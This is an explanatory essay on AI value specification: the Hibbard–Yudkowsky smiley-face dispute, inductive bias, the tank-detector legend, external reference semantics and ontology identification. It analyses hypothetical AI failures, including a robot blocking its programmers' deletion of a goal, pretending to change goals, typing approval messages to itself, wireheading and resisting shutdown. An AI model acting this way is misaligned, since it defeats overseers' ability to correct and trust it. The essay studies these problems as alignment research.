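Only the second example depends on where the machine draws the boundary of a category. In the first, the machine bypasses the people and goes directly to where the total is stored, so nobody has to mistake anything for a button press.

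In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that quoted Hibbard's 2001 column as an example of technical failure and asked whether Hibbard's proposal would end with a galaxy full of tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it would certainly not be fooled by molecular smileys. He asked Yudkowsky not to assume "such a poor implementation" of the idea.

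In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's objection rests on contradictory assumptions, since it describes a machine intelligent enough to take control of the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He also accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

They are compatible in the 2001 column's design because the recogniser is separate from the rest of the machine. Engineers train the recogniser in a simple machine, then fix it in place. The rest of the machine could become capable enough to represent accurately what a molecular smiley is while the recogniser still counted it as a smile. The hospital robot could likewise store the fact that the training mannequin is plastic while its detector still wrote HUMAN beside the mannequin's name.

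Hibbard's other, stronger point is that nobody would have to use a crude recogniser, and a good one would surely not mistake a smiley for a human face. The argument then turned to what makes a recogniser good.

### Telling things apart and classifying them

Yudkowsky replied the next day that Hibbard was measuring stupidity by distance from what Hibbard wanted. He argued that a network the size of a galaxy, given the same examples, could settle on the same unwanted category as a small one. His essay *Magical Categories* (2008) developed the point two years later and separated two abilities that Hibbard's reply had treated as one. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a computer only has to check whether their pixels are the same. Classifying a new picture as a smile or not is a different kind of task, because nothing in the picture itself marks it as one or the other.

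Yudkowsky imagined a machine trained on smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. It later becomes superintelligent and encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. Its category could include or exclude the smileys and still fit every example it was given. Excluding them seems obvious to people because they know what they want the machine to do. But someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

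In "Magical Categories", Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *magical category* for a simple word, such as "happy" or "good", that a designer mistakenly expects to specify all the behaviour they want.

### Counting the categories

The examples leave many possible categories open. Suppose the hospital's detector responds to three yes-or-no features: whether a thing has the outline of a person, is warm, and moves. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible descriptions. A category includes or excludes each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible categories. LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace* gives the general formula, in which *n* such features allow 2ⁿ descriptions and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ categories.

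A trainer labels five of the eight descriptions.

| Outline | Warm | Moves | Example | Trainer's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nurse walking | Human |
| Yes | Yes | No | Patient asleep | Human |
| No | Yes | No | Radiator | Not human |
| No | No | Yes | Cart | Not human |
| No | No | No | Chair | Not human |
| Yes | No | Yes | Training mannequin | None |
| Yes | No | No | Man just pulled from an icy river | None |
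| No | Yes | Yes | Patient in a wheelchair, buried in blankets | None |

The labels rule out every category that disagrees with any of them. Each of the three unlabelled descriptions can still be in or out, so 2³ = 8 categories remain. Four include the mannequin and four exclude it. The eight also split evenly on each of the other two unlabelled descriptions, so the labels alone give no reason to include or exclude any of the three.

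The learner must still decide, and it does so using preferences it had before it saw any examples. Machine-learning researchers call these its *inductive bias*. A learner that prefers short rules will choose "has the outline of a person", the only single feature that matches all five labels. It will then protect the mannequin and the man from the river, but not the patient in the wheelchair. A very cautious learner might accept only the descriptions that the trainer labelled human, and so reject all three.

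The category the trainer wants includes both patients and excludes the mannequin. It is one of the eight that remain, but neither learner would choose it because it needs a longer rule. Under that rule, a moving thing counts if it is warm, and a still thing if it has the outline of a person.

Even this category is unsafe if the planner is resourceful. Suppose the robot has learned how blankets affect its detector, and Anna is lying in the corridor again. If the robot drops a blanket over her, the detector registers something warm and still with no visible outline, the same features it registers for a radiator. HUMAN(ANNA) disappears from the list, the goal formula is true whatever happens next, and the planner treats the corridor as open. None of the eight surviving categories would prevent this, because the trainer correctly labelled the radiator as not human, and so all eight exclude anything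 with the same features. The engineer needs a detector that responds to more features, or one that keeps a record of who was there a moment ago.

With eight descriptions, the trainer can label the last three, and each new label halves the number of classifications that still fit. Yudkowsky's example in "Magical Categories" shows why this doesn't work for real camera images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of ways to sort them into smiles and everything else is 2 raised to that 19,729-digit number. A million labelled pictures would reduce the exponent by one million, which makes no practical difference.

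Taken alone, this counting argument would also prove that no child can learn the word "dog", yet children learn it after meeting a few dogs, and machines learn to recognise dogs too. The argument shows that examples aren't enough to teach a concept without inductive bias, but it doesn't show that the bias will be a bad one.

*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, an earlier essay that Yudkowsky relies on here, shows both sides of this with the example of learning which days are good for tennis. Days vary in sky, temperature, humidity and wind, which gives 24 kinds of day and 16,777,216 possible categories. A learner that considers only rules that require particular values for some features and ignore the others has just 109 categories to choose from. Even with forty yes-or-no features, about 64 examples could be enough to find the right rule of this type, provided each one eliminated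 half of the remaining candidates. A learner that considered every possible category would need more than a trillion examples. But the restricted learner can never learn "sunny or warm", because it doesn't consider rules of that form.

### Whether the learner's preferences match ours

The dispute therefore depends on how a learner extends a category to cases unlike its examples. Yudkowsky expected trouble with goal terms because when people use words such as "smile" or "murder" to direct someone's behaviour, they decide what the words cover partly according to what they value. He called such categories unnatural. By contrast, people apply "dog" mainly to a natural group of similar animals.

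His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long public dispute. A machine could study labelled pictures of every living and dead person in ancient Greece and still have no basis for deciding whether switching off her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures. People who disagreed about Schiavo also had plenty of examples, and they still had to argue about her case.

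HUMAN and HARMED are both partly unnatural categories, which is why the frozen embryos in the fertility clinic are a hard case. But anyone who looks under the blankets can see that the patient is human, and a better detector would include him. The argument from unnatural categories is strongest where people would disagree, so it gives little reason to expect a well-trained machine to confuse people with molecular smileys.

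Recent experiments give some support to the worry about unfamiliar cases, though in much milder forms. Quigley and Maynard's agent failed on a new combination of familiar words. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's correct answers fitted both the right rule and a general leaning towards the more demanding option, so a trainer who saw only those answers could not have known which the model had learned.

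Neither result involves anything as strange as a galaxy of smileys. Both learners were right far more often than wrong, which no one would expect from the number of surviving categories alone. A modest error rate is reassuring if unusual cases turn up by chance, but less so for the robot with the printer, because it would spend its time on the cases its detector got wrong.

### The tank detector

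A well-known example of a machine learning the wrong category is a story about the US Army. In the version in "Magical Categories", researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. It correctly classified another 50 of each, but did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather.

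Yudkowsky warned that the tank story might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions, which differ in nearly every detail. In some, the network had learned the difference between the angles of morning and afternoon shadows. In another, the American tanks stood in the sun and the Russian ones under cloud. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, told a version in which somebody had developed two rolls of film differently. The essay traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers he was asking about had put their photographs together carefully enough to avoid the problem.

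A similar story about a network that learned to recognise snow instead of wolves has a real source, but the researchers had trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would notice. Minsky also described a friend in Italy whose machine could distinguish Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and found that the notes in the bottom corner of the page were enough to tell them apart.

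The reasoning in the tank story holds whether or not the story is true. The second hundred photographs came from the same source as the first, so they could not reveal a flaw that both sets shared. But people often tell the story as evidence of how easily this happens, and a legend can't support that claim. The essay concludes that such flaws in training data are real but that the story exaggerates them, and it recommends paying more attention to machines that pursue the wrong goals.

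Hibbard raised a different objection in an email of 7 June 2006. He argued that the tank detector was a failure of intelligence, while Yudkowsky needed an example of a machine that was intelligent but unfriendly. The objection is reasonable, because the tank detector was useless and so posed no threat. The example supports the Friendly AI argument only if the poor detector is part of a capable machine, as in Hibbard's 2001 column.

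### Letting people correct the machine

Hibbard had already changed that arrangement in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), which proposed that a machine should never stop learning to recognise humans and their happiness, because the world would keep changing, especially once such machines existed. One set of processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness and be rewarded when people agreed with the results. Another set would learn how to behave and be rewarded when the first set detected happiness. In the 2006 emails, Hibbard explicitly repudiated the hard-wired version.

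This is an improvement because people can keep giving the robot new examples. The first time it tapes a smiling picture to the wall, a nurse can tell it that pictures don't count. In his longest email, of 15 June 2006, Hibbard added that people nearly always agree about what is human and what isn't, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to make the same classifications if it was rewarded for agreeing with them.

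Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two proposals, because a machine would also have to recognise agreement, which raises the same problem. He suggested that the machine might manufacture tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" He also argued in his reply of 6 June that the corrections would come too late. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it can make them, the rewards from trillions of smileys would far outweigh a few frantic frowns.

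That last argument assumes that the machine goes from harmless to unstoppable without a stage at which its mistakes are visible and still small. If its abilities grow gradually, people will have many chances to object to a taped-up picture before it can build anything worse. The two relied on different forecasts of how quickly a machine will gain power, and counting categories can't settle which forecast is right.

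Hibbard's wording has a more basic problem, because the machine learns who is human from the agreement of "the currently recognized set of humans". If its first attempt leaves out the patient under the blankets, his protests don't count as disagreement, since he isn't in the set. If it includes a mannequin with a recorded voice, the recording can count as agreement. Mistakes about who is human can therefore prevent their own correction, much as Asimov's Solarian robots would have had no reason to ask a visitor whether visitors were human. Engineers could avoid this by deciding separately whose agreement counts, but they would then need a reliable list of people, which the hospital lacked.

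Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design that met six conditions. The machine would recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and would understand what makes each of them happy in the long term. It would give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. It would also count everyone who had died as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people.

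Yudkowsky compared the whole list to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The rule about the dead closes the loophole that worried Hibbard in 2001, but it opens another. A machine that followed it would have an overwhelming reason to keep every patient alive, including one in great pain who had refused further treatment. Hibbard could add an exception for such patients, but somebody would then have to look for loopholes in the exception.

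### Would an intelligent machine pursue the test at all?

Hibbard disagreed most deeply with the premise that a program pursues whatever its test accepts. In the 2003 email, he argued that this describes a simple stimulus-response loop, not an intelligent mind. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles. As the child learns about the world, it connects those rewards to a rich understanding of who she is. Hibbard wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he was never tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

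He also accused Yudkowsky's side of having no alternative. The mannequin objection, he argued, would apply to *any* grounded definition of a value, meaning one tied to something a machine can detect. The Friendly AI guidelines avoided it only by leaving their value words ungrounded, which let a company or government interpret them however it liked.

The criticism of the guidelines was fair, and Yudkowsky had conceded earlier that month that his design was incomplete. Hibbard's example of his wife is less persuasive. He cared about her and not only about the sound, but that is a fact about how people develop. It doesn't show that a machine rewarded for the sound would develop the same way. People also don't always behave as he described. Many take drugs that produce pleasure directly, although they know that nothing good has happened.

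The premise is beyond dispute for a hand-coded planner, because the planner has no standard except its goal formula. It is less certain for a machine shaped by rewards, which is harder to predict because rewards can leave it with habits or aims that differ from the test its trainers used. The machine might turn out better than the test, as Hibbard hoped, or worse in a way the test didn't detect.

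Hibbard eventually found a serious fault in his own proposal, different from the one Yudkowsky had pressed. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he accepted that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, which he said made the smiley-face argument moot. He still did not accept the Friendly AI position in general, and in that year's *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* he called its supporters "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* mentions more recent critics who agree with him that reducing happiness to a number of smileys could hardly count as intelligence.

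The error that Hibbard admitted can happen without molecular smileys or any other misclassification, because the modified people would be real and really would be satisfied. "Magical Categories" describes a grislier version, in which the machine has learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles and wires people's faces into permanent ones. Both machines classify correctly and still do something terrible, like the robot that could run Anna over as long as it treated her afterwards.

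These failures come from choosing the wrong goal, so connecting its terms more accurately to the world would not prevent them. But a programmer can't easily remove them by rewriting the goal, because each new version needs terms of its own, such as "consent" or "really happy", and somebody then has to convey their boundaries. Yudkowsky concluded in 2008 that the solution had to be something other than written definitions or training on labelled examples. If a programmer has typed HUMAN into a file, the program would therefore have to treat its test for HUMAN as possibly mistaken.

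## Goals that point to something outside the program

Yudkowsky's 2001 book *Creating Friendly AI* describes a design called *external reference semantics*, in which a program treats the goal stored in its memory as a set of hypotheses about something outside the program. It treats corrections from its programmers as evidence about that thing. Yudkowsky later called the whole book obsolete, but other researchers have kept working on machines that are unsure of their own goals.

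### Why a program would protect a mistaken goal

Suppose a more capable hospital robot has three goals: deliver supplies (G1), harm nobody (G2) and keep patients in bed (G3). The programmers added G3 to prevent falls. The surgeons now want patients to walk soon after their operations, so the programmers decide to delete G3. The robot can predict its own behaviour and compares two futures.

| | Goals the robot will pursue | Current goals this will satisfy |
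|---|---|---|
| The programmers delete G3 | G1, G2 | 2 out of 3 |
| The robot prevents the deletion | G1, G2, G3 | 3 out of 3 |

The robot compares both futures using its current goals, so it prevents the deletion even without a survival instinct. Yudkowsky noted exceptions. For example, a program that will be destroyed unless it changes its goals might do better to change them or pretend to. The original hospital planner also wouldn't resist the deletion, because none of its action descriptions mention editing the goal file. The problem arises only for programs that can predict the effects of a change to their goals.

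Programs have no such reason to protect their *subgoals*. The robot calls the lift only to reach the ward. If it learns that the lift is broken, it stops calling the lift, and it would approve a rule to that effect in advance. Yudkowsky wanted programs to give up their main goals as readily, but a main goal doesn't serve any further goal that could justify dropping it.

One could add a further goal, such as satisfying the programmers. A short dialogue by Yudkowsky shows how this might go wrong. A programmer tells a program to love its mommy and daddy, and the program prepares to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer objects, it instead offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction with its goals.

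### Three ways to represent a goal

Yudkowsky compared three ways a program might represent its goal. His example uses a concept labelled G0025, which people would call "Friendliness".

1. *The goal is whatever concept G0025 contains.* The program can then succeed by changing what the concept contains. If the robot replaces "no human is harmed" with "the lights are on", it is still achieving the content of G0025, and with much less effort. Yudkowsky called this failure *wireheading*.
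2. *The goal is a fixed description*, such as "fulfil requests and don't violate people's wishes". Rewriting the concept no longer helps, because the program judges every future by the description it has now. But for the same reason it will resist programmers who try to correct the description, as the robot did with G3.
3. *The goal is something outside the program, which the description approximates.* The program might give its current description a probability of 92 per cent. Rewriting the description doesn't change the thing described, so the program gains nothing by cheating. It has a reason to accept corrections, because they may bring the description closer to the truth.

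The same distinction applies to ordinary beliefs. A program can change the colour stored under SKY from blue to green, but the sky stays blue. Yudkowsky admitted that a program that looks up what SKY refers to will only find another item in its own memory. But the program doesn't need direct access to the sky. It needs one concept for the sky, another for its concept of the sky, and different expectations about each. It should expect that editing its memory will change the concept but not the sky.

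If the robot is wrong about the sky's colour, its next camera image will show the error. Mistakes about goals are harder to correct, because the robot may wrongly believe that visitors don't count as HUMAN, and a visitor looks the same on camera whether or not the symbol is meant to include him. Somebody who knows what the goal was meant to cover has to correct the robot.

### What a programmer's answer is worth

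In Yudkowsky's worked example, a program evaluates an action X and assigns a 90 per cent probability to its being Friendly. It also models how its programmers will respond. The table divides 100,000 possible worlds by whether X is Friendly and what the programmers say about it.

| Programmers' response | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Chance that X is Friendly, given the response |
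|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |
| Total | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90% before any response |

If the programmers say yes, only the 72,100 worlds in the top row remain possible, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them. If they say no, X is unFriendly in 9,000 of the remaining 9,009 worlds, or 99.90 per cent. Silence is weak evidence that X is Friendly, because these programmers are more likely to comment on bad actions. They say nothing in about 20 per cent of the worlds where X is Friendly and 9 per cent of the worlds where it is unFriendly.

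The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on numbers that somebody had to choose. A single "no" can overturn the program's high initial estimate that X is Friendly because the model gives programmers almost no chance of condemning a Friendly action. The chosen numbers can also be wrong for a particular situation. If the programmers have gone home, they will be silent whether X is Friendly or not, so their silence should leave the estimate at 90 per cent. A robot with no information that the office was empty would count the silence as mild approval and raise the estimate.

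### Why the program would ask

A program that accepts corrections might still never ask for any. Yudkowsky argued that uncertainty about its description of the goal would give the program a reason to ask. In his example, a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the description and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, which gives an 81 per cent chance that the plan is Friendly.

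This leaves out the possibility that the description is wrong and the plan is Friendly anyway. If the two uncertainties are independent, and *q* is the chance that the plan is Friendly when the description is wrong, the full calculation is

Pr(Friendly) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × *q*.

The answer is between 81 and 91 per cent, so Yudkowsky's figure is the lowest possible value.

The missing term can change the program's decision. Suppose a second plan has only an 80 per cent chance of fitting the description, but would certainly be Friendly if the description were wrong, whereas the first plan certainly wouldn't. Yudkowsky's short calculation gives the first plan 81 per cent and the second 72. The full calculation gives them 81 and 82, so the program would choose the second. For the same reason, a robot that isn't sure its definition of HUMAN is right could have reason to steer round something that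 the definition excludes.

Yudkowsky expected that doubts about the description would usually affect all plans about equally, and so wouldn't change the program's choice. They matter when a plan would cut the program off from people who could improve the description. Suppose Friendliness requires one of two actions, and the program doesn't know which. If it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly when it asks and a 50 per cent chance when it doesn't, it can see that asking is better. A robot that reasoned like this would let the programmers delete G3, because their wish to delete it is evidence that it was a mistake.

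### When a probability is only a weight

Yudkowsky warned that a design can look like this one without working like it. A programmer could attach a number to each goal, call the numbers probabilities, and write a routine that raises a number whenever the word "yes" arrives. The program would then just have several goals of different strengths, and Yudkowsky remarked that calling such a strength a probability "doesn't make it one". The program would also have a reason to produce the word "yes" by whatever means.

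In the table of possible worlds, X is Friendly in 90,000 of the 100,000 worlds. Suppose the robot reaches the keyboard and types "X is Friendly" itself. It can do this in every world, so its estimate that X is Friendly should stay at 90 per cent. The message is evidence only when it depends on what the programmers know. A routine that responds to the words alone would still raise the estimate to 99.86 per cent.

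In a program with real probabilities, asking a question also can't raise the expected confidence in X. A yes would raise the confidence and a no would lower it much more, but the average over all possible responses, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 90 per cent.

To pass the test, the program has to distinguish messages the programmers typed from messages it typed itself, so it needs a symbol that refers to the programmers. Hibbard's revised design had a similar problem, because it depended on identifying whose agreement counted. PROGRAMMER is probably easier to ground than HUMAN, since it covers a few known people who can identify themselves. But giving the goal an external referent doesn't remove the grounding problem, because the program can find the goal only through people it has already identified.

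### Why believe the programmers?

At first, the program believes that its programmers know about Friendliness because they told it so. Yudkowsky admitted that this is circular but didn't think it fatal, because people who say they are reliable may be telling the truth. The program can also check how reliable they are. If the programmers make 100 statements with 95 per cent confidence and 95 turn out to be true, their confidence was justified. If they had claimed 99 per cent confidence in the same statements, the program should treat "99 per cent" as 95 per cent in future.

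Programmers can't make the program trust them more by exaggerating. They also can't remove its suspicions by claiming to be honest, because dishonest programmers would make the same claim. If the program reads about human nature and estimates a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers overstate everything, its confidence in what they tell it can't exceed 99.8 per cent. Yudkowsky thought a deliberate lie would be far more damaging than a mistake, because programmers who lied about the goal might also have lied about how to detect lies.

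These checks work best for statements the robot can test for itself, such as those about lifts. It can't test "visitors count as human" in the same way, so it has to judge how reliable the programmers are about the goal by how reliable they are about other things. That is a weak guide, because a programmer who is right about every lift in the building may still be wrong about whether HUMAN should cover frozen embryos.

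Yudkowsky also asked what the program should do when its programmers haven't told it anything. Suppose programmers tell a traffic program, one vehicle at a time, that each vehicle should travel to its destination at 40 miles per hour. A falling refrigerator then hits all the programmers before they can give an instruction for vehicle 4,145. If the program's goal is whatever they say, it has no basis for a guess. If it treats their statements as evidence of something with a consistent pattern, it can extrapolate from the other vehicles or work out what the programmers would probably have said.

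A program can act on even a weak guess. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent chance that its goal stays the same over time, and a 10 per cent chance that the programmers would have said 40 miles per hour. This gives a 1 per cent chance that the vehicle should go, and the program will send the vehicle unless it has a reason not to. An external referent therefore gives a program a reason to generalise from what it has been told, but the program may not generalise as people would. Yudkowsky later worried about this in machines that learn from pictures of smiles.

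### When the program stops listening

Later researchers described similar programs more formally. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, discusses an agent that has a probability distribution over different values and updates it with new information. The title refers to the danger that such an agent will try to influence which values it ends up with.

*Problem of fully updated deference* raises a different objection. An uncertain program defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. It could learn this by watching them, and would then have no reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may resist being shut down so that it can finish learning and pursue the goal itself.

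Defenders of uncertain goals can reply that this is harmless if the program learns the right goal. But its initial assumptions may lead it to the wrong one, even after it has considered all the evidence. It would then be as hard to correct as a program with a fixed description. A designer could try to prevent this by making the program believe that it can't learn anything about the goal from people's behaviour. But the program would then also have no reason to think that people know better than it does.

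Yudkowsky's numbers show how quickly programmers' answers might stop changing a program's conclusion. A "yes" multiplies the odds that X is Friendly by 80, and a "no" divides them by 9,000. The odds start at 9 to 1, so two programmers who say yes raise them to 57,600 to 1. If a third programmer then says no, the odds fall to 6.4 to 1, and the program still gives X about an 86 per cent chance of being Friendly.

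This calculation treats the three answers as independent, although colleagues often make the same mistakes. A more realistic model would make the program less confident after the second yes, and so more responsive to the third programmer's answer. But someone has to build that model correctly before the program becomes too confident for a correction to change its behavior.

### Carrying a goal to a new model

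A program may also replace the model of the world in which its goal is written. Philosophers and AI researchers call the kinds of things in such a model its *ontology*. The hospital planner's ontology consists of named individuals and places. Suppose the engineers replace the planner's model with one that divides the building into ten-centimetre cubes and records the temperature, density and movement in each. The new model predicts collisions much better, but none of its cubes is a person, so it is no longer clear what HUMAN applies to.

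In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) proposed a way to translate a program's goal from its old model of the world to a new one. A designer could avoid the need for translation by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which the program can still use after its model changes. De Blanc rejected this approach because the program might manipulate its readings.

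De Blanc's method starts with a utility function *U*₀ for the states of the old model. It then matches each state *s* in the new model to one or more states *t* in the old one. If φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that *s* corresponds to *t*, the new utility function is

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*₀(*t*),

where the sum runs over the old states. In words, a new state's score is the average score of the old states it corresponds to.

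The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc considers models with finitely many states, in which actions lead from one state to another and each state produces sensor readings. The method also uses a second map, from the old model back to the new one. If both maps are good, the program can translate a state of the new model into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The result should match the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the predicted sensor readings should match too. The program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

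In de Blanc's example, a robot believes that it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs of the method gave this translation:

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
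|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The old right end scored 1 and every other position scored 0. In the new model, position 5, the new right end, therefore scores 1 and the others score 0, so the robot goes there, as most people would expect.

Putnam's permutations don't undermine this result, because de Blanc assumed that the robot keeps the same sensors and motors. A map that reversed the corridor would preserve which positions are next to each other, but it would predict the wrong readings, since moving right would still take the robot towards the end where it gets the right-end reading. The sensors and motors therefore rule out the reversal, much as a camera can rule out interpretations that axioms allow.

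The method has more trouble with a goal in the middle. Suppose the robot's old goal was to stand at position 3, beside a patient's bed. The same translation gives new position 4 a score of 1 and new position 3 a score of about 0.5, so the robot goes to position 4. This is right if the bed is one step from the right end, but wrong if it is two steps from the left end. Both were true in the old model, so the robot can't find the answer by comparing the two models more carefully. It has to look for the bed or ask somebody.

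De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The paper also leaves open what to do if somebody replaces the robot's sensors or motors, which would remove the connection that kept the maps correctly oriented.

### Diamonds and nuclear physics

*Ontology identification* describes a machine whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is an easier target than human welfare because it can be clearly defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even so, Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives two ways to fail. The programmers might not know what the world is ultimately made of, or they might know exactly what diamond is but not how to find it in the machine's model.

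Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The machine's model represents a carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, with a list of the atoms bonded to it. Its goal is to maximize the number of type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects, which is how the programmers describe diamond. The machine then learns that atoms have parts. A person would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on making diamonds. The machine needs a rule for changing its goal in this way, and the programmers haven't given it one.

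If a machine can only consider worlds made of basic atoms, the simplest world that fits its evidence could be one where a giant computer, built from basic atoms, simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contains the computer, and would have no reason to make them in the real world.

External reference semantics seems well suited to this problem. If the machine regarded "type 6" as an approximate description of something outside itself, it could treat the discovery of nuclei as new information about carbon and ask its programmers when it was unsure. But *Ontology identification* points out that the machine might also lose track of the programmers. If its old model represented them as objects made of basic carbon atoms, the new model would contain no such objects.

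The machine could instead search the new model for something that fits a description of carbon, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Similarly, the hospital's engineers could run the old detector alongside the new model for a month and learn which groups of cubes were present when HUMAN(x) appeared on the list. This would probably find most of the people in the building, but it would also preserve the old detector's mistakes, including the mannequin.

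Adopting a new model can also lead to questions that couldn't be stated in the old one. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the machine has to decide whether it counts. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, but with smaller frontal cortexes and without the capacity for recursive language. A machine that redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities would also be deciding how much chimpanzees matter, and how much patients in the hospital matter if they have lost some of those abilities.

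These cases cast doubt on the idea that the goal points to something definite. In a discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one participant argues that a safety guarantee requires a true boundary between what a term covers and what it doesn't. Another replies that the boundary could leave some cases unsettled, such as how to classify a diamond that somebody has taken apart and reassembled molecule by molecule. The second view is more plausible for HUMAN, which clearly applies to Anna and clearly doesn't apply to a lamp. A program built on this view would have to detect unsettled cases and leave them to people, rather than search for an answer that doesn't exist.

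*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a University of Tartu thesis, argues that researchers have treated many problems of different difficulty as one. The examples support this, since an extra position in a corridor is much easier to deal with than the status of carbon-14. *Ontology identification* also predicts that trouble will start as soon as a machine finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows, long before it discovers new physics. The hospital's cubes are this kind of change.

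### Learning what another agent's symbols mean

The engineers who match cubes to people are translating between two models. In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) argues that symbol grounding in general is a practical problem of this kind, and that agents can solve it to some extent by gathering evidence.

Armstrong imagines a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, a script from ancient Crete that nobody can read. It is nearly useless to us, but a short text in both Linear A and English would make the whole encyclopaedia readable. This short key is enough because the writer's symbols and ours are already connected to the same world, so the key only has to match them up. No short key would work for a book of random marks, because the key would have to contain all the information about the world that the book lacks.

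Patterns in the text can also help. Suppose we think that "snark" means fur and that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal. Then "gavagai" probably means a rabbit if "snark" nearly always appears with it, and a meal if "snark" hardly ever does. This modest version of the reply from structure works here because other evidence has already narrowed the choice to two meanings.

Armstrong suggests asking what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, instead of whether they are grounded. If somebody reports how many people are in a room, we should usually trust the report more if they are in the room and we aren't. We should trust it less if the light is poor and the room contains a lifelike robot. Likewise, an engineer could find that HUMAN is a reliable sign of a person in the wards but not near the nursing school. That is more useful to know than whether the symbol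 is grounded in some absolute sense.

Armstrong also notes that we can interpret a concept that the other agent doesn't have. If somebody feels fear and disgust together only when they are cold, we can infer from this combination that they are cold, even if they have no concept of cold. Similarly, the engineers may find that some combination of items in the new model corresponds to HUMAN, even though no single item does.

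This account assumes that the interpreter's own symbols already refer to things, so it doesn't explain how reference begins. But a programmer only needs to know whether the robot's symbol matches the word "human".

### Whether different learners form the same concepts

Translation is much easier if both sides already have similar concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. They must therefore do most of the search for possible meanings before they hear the word. This suggests that the enormous number of possible categories is less of an obstacle than it looks, at least for learners who form the same concepts as their teachers.

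Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee this. Suppose two learners make the same predictions about people's faces and voices. One learner's model contains a hidden variable Λ that explains every connection between face and voice, so that anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about a person's voice by seeing their face. The other learner has a concept *C* that it can determine from either the face or the voice alone. Then *C* can also be determined from Λ.

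Given the value of Λ, the face and the voice are independent, but each still determines *C*. Two independent variables can both determine the same quantity only if that quantity is constant, so the value of Λ determines *C*.

If *C* is HUMAN, any learner that fully explains how faces go with voices has the information needed to tell who is human, whatever else its model contains. The result also tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

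A *natural latent* is a variable that explains the connection between two observations and can be determined from either one alone. The temperature of a gas is an example. We can measure it in any small region, and once we know it, the details of one region give us almost no further information about a distant one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a learner's variable that explains this connection is guaranteed to be recoverable from other learners' models only if it is a natural latent.

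Goal terms don't always meet these conditions. Mannequins have human faces, so in a hospital that uses them, a face alone doesn't determine whether HUMAN applies. HARMED is further from meeting the conditions, because harm involves a comparison that a single observation may not reveal. Another learner might still have the concept of harm, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Even when the guarantee applies, somebody has to find the concept in the other learner's model.

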